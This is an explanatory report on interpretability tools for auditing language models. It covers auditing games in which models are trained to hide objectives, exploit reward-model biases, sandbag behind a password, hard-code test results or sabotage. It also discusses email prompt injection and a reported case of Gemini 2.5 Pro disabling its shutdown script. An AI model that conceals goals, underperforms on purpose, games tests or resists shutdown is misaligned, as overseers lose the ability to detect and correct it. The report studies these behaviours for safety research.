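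Anthropic has released the NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers can test the method, but they cannot repeat the readings on Claude without its weights. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a research centre for AI security, compares the June card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves.

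### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, gives a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. The researchers make a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and calculate how this changes the final layer's vector, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

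$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in one vector affects each number in another. A single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to require. Averaging keeps mainly the general part. To read a new activation, the researchers compute

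$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

$J_\ell$ stands in for all the remaining layers, norm rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that such an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. Each direction already corresponds to a word, so it doesn't need to be labeled separately as an SAE feature does.

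In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads suspicious internet search results, and the lens shows that it has internally classified them as a prompt injection. If the email assistant similarly classified the line about the accounts in the fourth email as an attack before writing anything, an auditor could see that.

Some evidence suggests that models use these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The lens is only an approximation. Unless extended, it covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mainly the next word in the last few.

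An outside comparison by Gupta and Tembey raises a more serious doubt about using the lens to catch injections. The lens did little better than chance on the attacks that Gemma obeyed, whereas in the Sonnet example, the model had noticed the injected search results.

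## Do features help auditors find behaviour that a model hides?

When concealment features were active during a cover-up, Anthropic could not check its interpretation of the agent against a known answer. In an auditing game, researchers know the answer because they train a model to have a specific hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it, and the researchers can compare how often they succeed with and without a given tool. In these games, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have occasionally pointed auditors towards the hidden behaviour, but simpler methods have usually worked better.

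### A model that exploits its own scoring

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained their model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

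This is only modest evidence for SAEs, because auditors could also find the objective without them. When the model had to continue a third-person description of "the assistant", 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in the game was also trained on the synthetic documents. That probably made it more likely to contain relevant features.

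AI agents have since played the same auditing game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The 13% is close to Anthropic's figure for auditors with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data.

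Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE trained on ordinary Llama. Among the 20 strongest features at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, they found one that is active wherever the model exploits a bias, whether by adding needless decimals, recommending films or urging people to vote. It is also active on the synthetic documents. An SAE trained on the original model can therefore detect something about an objective that the model acquired later. But in ordinary Llama this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

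An independent researcher ran a small exploratory comparison on the released model and data. For each of 3,573 prompts, the data contain one answer that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each answer and reported 43 features that were significantly more active for concealment. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation.

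These features may partly reflect wording. When concealing, the model often praises the question or uses stock phrases about being an AI. One of the features with the largest differences differed about half as much in ordinary Llama, which has no such objective to hide. The researcher did not steer or ablate any of the features, so the comparison doesn't show that they contribute to concealment.

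### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* provides 56 models, because results from a single model can't show which tools work in general. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. Some behaviours appear in most conversations and others only in particular circumstances.

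The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. At this stage, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%, according to the *AuditBench* announcement. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Half were trained only on rewritten answers that left out the confession. The other half were also given the original confessions as examples to avoid, which made them confess even less.

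The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool gives the investigator a fixed list of feature labels. The features come from generic prompts, such as asking what the model would reveal in debug mode, and from an SAE trained on ordinary Llama. The investigator can't request features for its own conversations, so it can't check which features were active when the model wrote an answer it finds suspicious.

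The most successful tools were black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format; in user sampling, it writes the user's next message; and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

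| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The two best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, and steering along a direction derived from prefilled confessions. On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

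Access to activations can still help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a newer honesty-steering tool on the models trained on documents. The investigator succeeded in roughly 83% to 91% of runs with steering, compared with 42% to 44% without it. Scaffolded text completion, the best black-box method on these models, had already reached 83% to 87%, so the new tool performs about as well. It steers with a direction computed from contrasting examples and does not use an SAE.

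### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

The SAE tool helped most clearly on a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. The improvement came because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

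Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating. *AuditBench* calls this a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent that receives it does no better.

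Hindsight explains part of the gap. To evaluate a tool on its own, the researchers told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and had it judge whether each output pointed towards that behaviour. A clue is much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. An investigator who doesn't know it has to pick out the programming feature from a long list of labels, guess what might be wrong, and design a test for it.

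Agents also use their tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text completion tool, they never called it, which helps explain why the scaffolded version did so much better. Other tools distracted them. For example, steering models towards honesty often produced admissions of faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and the researchers say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The low success rate with SAEs may therefore be due as much to this investigator as to the features.

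The scoring is also lenient. Every model in the benchmark has something to find, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. A tool that makes auditors suspicious of everything could therefore do quite well, but a developer who relied on it would waste a lot of time on harmless models.

### When some of the models are innocent

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared three innocent models and two that sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which were which. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

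One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller Llama model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges that required tools, depending on how the tool descriptions were indented. To mislead the blue team, the red team gave two of the innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The third innocent model was an ordinary small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

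The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying linear probes for deception, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three innocent models to be sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model it was confident should be deployed. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example greatly improved its performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

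The probes had pointed to Cedar in the first phase, with raised scores on many of the tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on this. Its caution was understandable, because double negatives also raised the scores, as the red team had hoped, and the probes failed on Oak.

The blue team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which both derive from that model. They remain "largely divided" on whether this would have helped.

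Some of the features look suspicious. In all 100 ordinary chat samples, a feature labelled as explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten strongest. In Oak, a feature for rejecting the user's request was among the ten strongest in 60 of those samples, although the requests were harmless. Neither feature was prominent in ordinary Llama on the same samples.

A blue team could also easily have suspected ordinary Llama of sandbagging. On the capability tests, its strongest feature was one for explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, though it never explicitly refused. A more relevant feature, for acknowledging that information may be incorrect, was more active when Cedar sandbagged than when the password unlocked it, but only after an adjustment for the feature's level in ordinary chat. Its activity correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and in Oak it didn't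 distinguish the two conditions.

Some of these readings may come from applying the SAE to an altered model. A feature labelled as Indonesian and Malay grammar was among Cedar's ten strongest in 81 of the 100 chat samples. It also appears to be one of those that stood out in the comparison of concealing and confessing answers, where ordinary Llama showed almost no difference. Perhaps further training shifts a model's activations enough to switch on features that have little to do with the text.

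The most serious doubts are about false alarms. The follow-up could not settle them because it left out the three models without hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues also knew which models had hidden behaviour when they looked. They suggest ablating or steering the suspicious features as a next step.

### From planted behaviours to faults that arise by themselves

A behaviour that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find. According to work cited in *AuditBench*, narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops over all of training may be more diffuse. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own supposed bias may also have features for the subject of those documents, whether or not those features drive the behaviour. This would help explain why models trained on such documents were easier to audit.

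Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model directly, so it didn't need to reason about whether or how to underperform. It may not represent itself as sandbagging. A model that works out this strategy itself might leave evidence in its chain of thought and have stronger features for deception. The games therefore don't give a simple upper or lower limit on how well SAEs would do in a real audit.

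Evidence on faults that nobody planted is mixed. Anthropic's SAE search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts found some, such as an agent looking for information about how its task would be scored. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, however, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real use and tested how changes to the prompt affected them. Agents with tools that read activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting the effect of a prompt change is a different task from discovering a fault, but it is a reasonable test of whether an auditor understands a fault's cause.

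Some models in *AuditBench* had an unplanned fault. After answering, they went on to write the user's reply as well. An automated reader found this in about 20% of 11,060 investigation transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. A bug in the training data caused the fault, and the researchers fixed it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They found the fault just by reading text, where it was plainly visible.

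An audit before release can catch visible faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model like Cedar.

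The games are also very different from the case of an email assistant that drops its task after reading a stranger's message. In most of them, investigators look for a lasting tendency, often in short conversations, whereas the assistant may behave well until one email arrives. The closest case in *AuditBench* is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this, perhaps because generic prompts don't involve an Anthropic researcher. Scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model itself wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

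Recording features during the assistant's real work would avoid the problem of generic prompts, but auditors would have far more to read. Some tasks in the sandbagging game had many steps, and Oak's tool failures on the hacking challenges made the blue team suspicious. The team could not rule out that a model that wasn't sandbagging would fail in the same way, and the trusted small model used for comparison made some similar mistakes.

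## How far can a feature and its label be trusted?

A feature's label is a guess and may have little to do with what the model is doing, as the Indonesian and Malay grammar feature in the sandbagging game suggests. The feature itself comes from one training run of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one dictionary size. If the developers had trained the SAE again, or used a larger dictionary, the email assistant's auditor might have seen different features on the stranger's email.

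### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, which they define as a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the concepts a model really uses.

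One reason is feature splitting. In one published example, a small SAE has a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE has three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. A small SAE for the email assistant might have one feature for instructions in documents, while a larger one might have separate features for payment requests, forwarding requests and other instructions. An auditor who watched only the payment feature would miss the other kinds of instruction.

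Leask and colleagues added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones to test whether the larger SAEs only divide up information the smaller ones already have. They worked mostly on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. An added feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction supplies missing information, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. They found both kinds. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure" that has no close match in an SAE with 768. The smaller SAE's average squared error is 3.29 where that feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere.

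Small SAE dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones tend to merge concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine features, even though they add no information.

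Leask and colleagues tested for such mergers by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It expressed each of 49,152 directions as a sum of a few simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein became a combination of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave out much of each feature.

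Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This works for exploration, but in an audit the choice could affect the verdict. An auditor who tries five dictionaries and reports only the one with a suspicious feature makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Training the same dictionary again

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

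Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. Taking one SAE as the reference, they calculated how many of the other 95 had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

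Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, and $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th SAE. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the latter share only to about 8%. These results are better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model is older and the dictionary much smaller.

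Gerasimov and colleagues also give the best response to the concern that features vary with the random seed. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. They also lay in much the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, even though their individual directions differed. An auditor may therefore get a reproducible result by looking at the whole region, even when a single feature would not give one.

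This is less reassuring for rare events. The researchers measured importance on ordinary web text, where a feature for instructions planted in tool results would rarely be active. Such a feature could look unimportant there and still matter a great deal to the email assistant. An auditor can protect against an unlucky seed by training several SAEs with different seeds and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way without losing reconstruction accuracy.

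### A good label for the wrong reason

Recurrence is also a useful check on labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Automatic tests still gave some labels high scores, but very few of the features recurred across seeds.

A label can mislead in a trained model too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The model got 79.7% right. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes was about 56 times as active on failures. Its label was about cryptographic keys, yet had scored 96 out of 100 in automatic checks.

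The feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", so its activity does not show that thoughts of encryption were disrupting the model. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with this object, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Ablating the feature did not fix the failures, and the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences went from three to two. The feature was tied to a word that causes failures, but the source of the failures within the model may lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

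Moghadasi and Ghaderi then repeated the analysis on five random draws of sentences, using the same SAE. In every draw, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the sentences about keys, but the cryptography feature ranked first in only one. The change in ranking was modest, because the features that replaced it had scored almost as high in the first draw, but an auditor who reported only the top feature would have named four different features across the five draws.

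A dictionary's average label score can also be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that some features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make little sense. A plain average gives these features the same weight as features that almost never appear, although an auditor will encounter them far more often. The team therefore recommends weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

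### Cases that a feature misses

People usually label a feature by looking at texts where it is active, so they miss texts where it should have been active but wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate in this way. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages where the feature was active and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

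Researchers tested an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, and most of the features did well. But of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Poor passages don't explain these failures. In a blind test, human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

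One known cause is absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use one fewer active feature by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Similarly, a feature for "instruction inside a document" might stay at zero on an email that asks for the quarterly accounts, because a narrower feature for requests to forward files is active instead. This is another reason why a zero doesn't show that a document contains no instruction.

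Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. A larger SAE covers concepts that a smaller one misses, but its individual features are less reliable on average. Sensitivity could well be even lower for rare behaviour, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rarely active or that needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. A feature for a planted instruction could easily be both rarely active and dependent on a longer context.

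### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAE training penalises errors by their size, regardless of their importance. Suppose an activation is (3, 0.3), and the second number encodes whether a request came from the employee or from a stranger. Setting it to zero adds only 0.09 to the squared error, while the activation's squared length is 9.09. An SAE could therefore capture 99% of the squared length and still lose the information the auditor wanted about who made the request.

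Smith and colleagues found signs of such a loss in practice. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, using either the original activations or an SAE's reconstruction of them. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data and by 0.048 on new sources of data with new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts reduced the second gap only to 0.039. A reconstruction that seems almost perfect on familiar data can therefore lack information that a detector needs in a new setting. An auditor can reduce this risk by also running a probe on the original activations.

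### Where simpler methods do as well

Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe on the original activations worked better on new data than detectors built from SAE features. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that data. Single features did much worse, and probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but transferred less well. The researchers had expected SAE features to be at their best in new settings, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should ignore accidental cues.

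In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also tested whether SAEs had advantages in several other uses, such as finding accidental cues and poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that apparent gains repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong method to compare with. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results are similar. A classifier on the 100 best features predicted GPT-2's failures with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for a classifier on the raw activations.

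Lamsiyah and colleagues draw separate conclusions on whether SAEs recover the right concepts, whether people can interpret them and whether they are useful:

- **Recovery** can fail because of the shape of the concept, the number of features allowed to be active, the training data or the encoder. In one artificial test with known concepts, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features and only 23.4% with 50.
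- **Interpretation** needs a label that also holds up on near misses, texts that resemble the concept but should not activate the feature.
- **Usefulness** depends on the task and on what the SAE is up against. In a test of steering a model's output language, ordinary activation differences scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

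They advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and with an ordinary steering direction when the aim is to change behaviour. They find an SAE more compelling for discovery, or when one dictionary can serve many questions. An auditor who wants to know whether the email assistant is obeying a stranger has a known target, and so would start with a probe under this advice, provided labelled examples exist and the probe doesn't simply learn a shortcut.

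### Is the whole approach misguided?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving SAE research lower priority. They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call SAEs useless.

AI Frontiers' essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) rejects the broader attempt to explain models through their neurons and circuits. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay also cites past failures, such as maps that supposedly showed which parts of an image a model relied on but barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead.

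The point about unusual cases applies directly to an injected email. But it is mainly an objection to complete explanations, and an auditor may only need to answer a narrow question. The alternative favored in AI Frontiers also involves reading activations, and it is closer to the linear probes that provide most of the evidence about whose instructions a model follows.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has argued that partial understanding is useful. According to the summary of his interview with the podcast host Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, as long as other techniques cover what is missed. This argument is reasonable for ordinary faults but weaker against an attacker, who can keep rewording an email until it goes undetected.

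The team set out its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* around the start of December 2025. It now judges methods by whether they help with specific tasks, and no longer aims at near-complete reverse engineering. One of its examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple direction. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

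Sometimes the team did not need to examine activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied.

One commenter on the essay objected that judging research by its foreseeable impact will discourage the most important discoveries, because nobody can predict their uses. The team concedes this may be true and thinks some researchers in the field should keep following their curiosity.

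The strongest argument for SAEs is that they sometimes reveal things nobody was looking for. The DeepMind team credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. An SAE also exposed a flaw in the data for the harmful-request experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such cues by other means, but the DeepMind researchers are not sure they would have noticed this one without the SAE.

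Anthropic's search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts is an example closer to agents. In both cases, people could check the finding by reading the text, so they needed the label only to find the right place. A wrong label would have wasted some of their time. If an auditor has no such check and relies on the label to decide what an agent intended, a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict.

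### What an audit with features costs

An ordinary SAE works for one model at one layer. Covering every layer of a 60-layer agent would take 60 SAEs, or 300 if the auditor trained each one with five seeds to see which features recur. With 65,000 features each, even the 60 SAEs would need 3.9 million labels. For chat models, Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and training it a little further on chat transcripts, which takes less compute than training a new one. The auditor would still have to recheck the SAE whenever the developer updated the model.

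Comparing two models is harder still, because features with the same number in different dictionaries are unrelated, and researchers cannot directly compare directions from models whose activation vectors have different lengths. They have to match features by how they behave on the same texts. If one email assistant shows twice as many active "deception" features as another, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the assistants. If a developer trains a model against any detector of this kind, the model may learn to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

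## Should inspection of a model's internals be required by rule?

Anthropic reads the activations of its own agents voluntarily, and outsiders cannot check the results because they don't have the weights. A legal duty could change this. Several US states now have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and Illinois will require independent audits. But an audit doesn't have to involve looking inside a model, and developers have so far given the access needed for that only on their own terms.

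### Audit laws that leave the method open

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the law also sets requirements for the auditors' access and for reporting, retaining and publishing their results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

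LegiScan's summary doesn't mention activations or interpretability. An auditor could presumably meet a duty of this kind by examining documents, test results and logs, so a developer that had never trained a probe could pass.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither requires annual third-party audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the notable difference.

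*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind the Californian law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can check their claims. Under this approach, evidence from a model's internals matters if a company chooses to rely on it. The paper defends this flexibility by arguing that regulating too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting too long may leave society exposed. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. That need would be even more urgent if the state wanted auditors who can interpret activations.

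These laws would probably have little effect on the email assistant. They focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, whereas a leak of one firm's quarterly accounts is an ordinary security breach. The company that built the assistant may also be only a customer of the model's developer. An auditor might still have good reason to study injections, because an agent that controls important infrastructure could do far more harm if it obeyed a stranger.

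The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work with them to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures and monitoring, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo wants outside evaluators to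 work inside the company with the same access as employees. An evaluator with that access could, in principle, load a model from the middle of training, record its activations and edit them.

In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

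The terms of an inspection arrangement matter a great deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

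METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities in looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its access includes sampling from checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and reading transcripts and monitoring records. Sampling produces text, so METR could see how a checkpoint behaves, but METR would need more access to run a probe on one. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

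Good access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A developer could easily object to publishing details of its models' internals for the same reason, though this assessment wasn't about activations. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also allows confidential information to be redacted, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A rule could let a regulator read the unredacted evidence even when the public can't.

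A law could also make later inspection possible without requiring any inspection now. The developer would only need to keep the weights and the exact sequence of tokens the model processed, because anyone with both can recompute the activations. For an agent like Codex, that sequence would include any shortened version that replaced the earlier conversation. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, all the activations for a transcript of 50,000 tokens take up about 66 gigabytes, while the tokens take up 0.2 megabytes at four bytes each.

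After the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators would have needed both a preserved copy of the model and a right to have someone run it, because OpenAI had taken it out of use.

### Who asks for interpretability by name?

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, come closest to proposing a mandate. They argue that training a model to produce better outputs can leave unsafe internal processes intact, so an auditor needs causal evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable modules and neurons that each serve few functions. The models would also have "audit hooks" that keep unalterable logs linking each decision to the internal circuits behind it.

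Much of the pressure to inspect a model's internals would come from private bodies. Certifiers would repeat standard intervention tests on each new version of a model, insurers would assess how robust its safety-critical circuits are, and buyers would require traceability in their contracts. Sengupta and colleagues write that third-party interpretability audits, public benchmarks and regulatory mandates "could align economic incentives with safety goals", but they don't set out the terms of a mandate.

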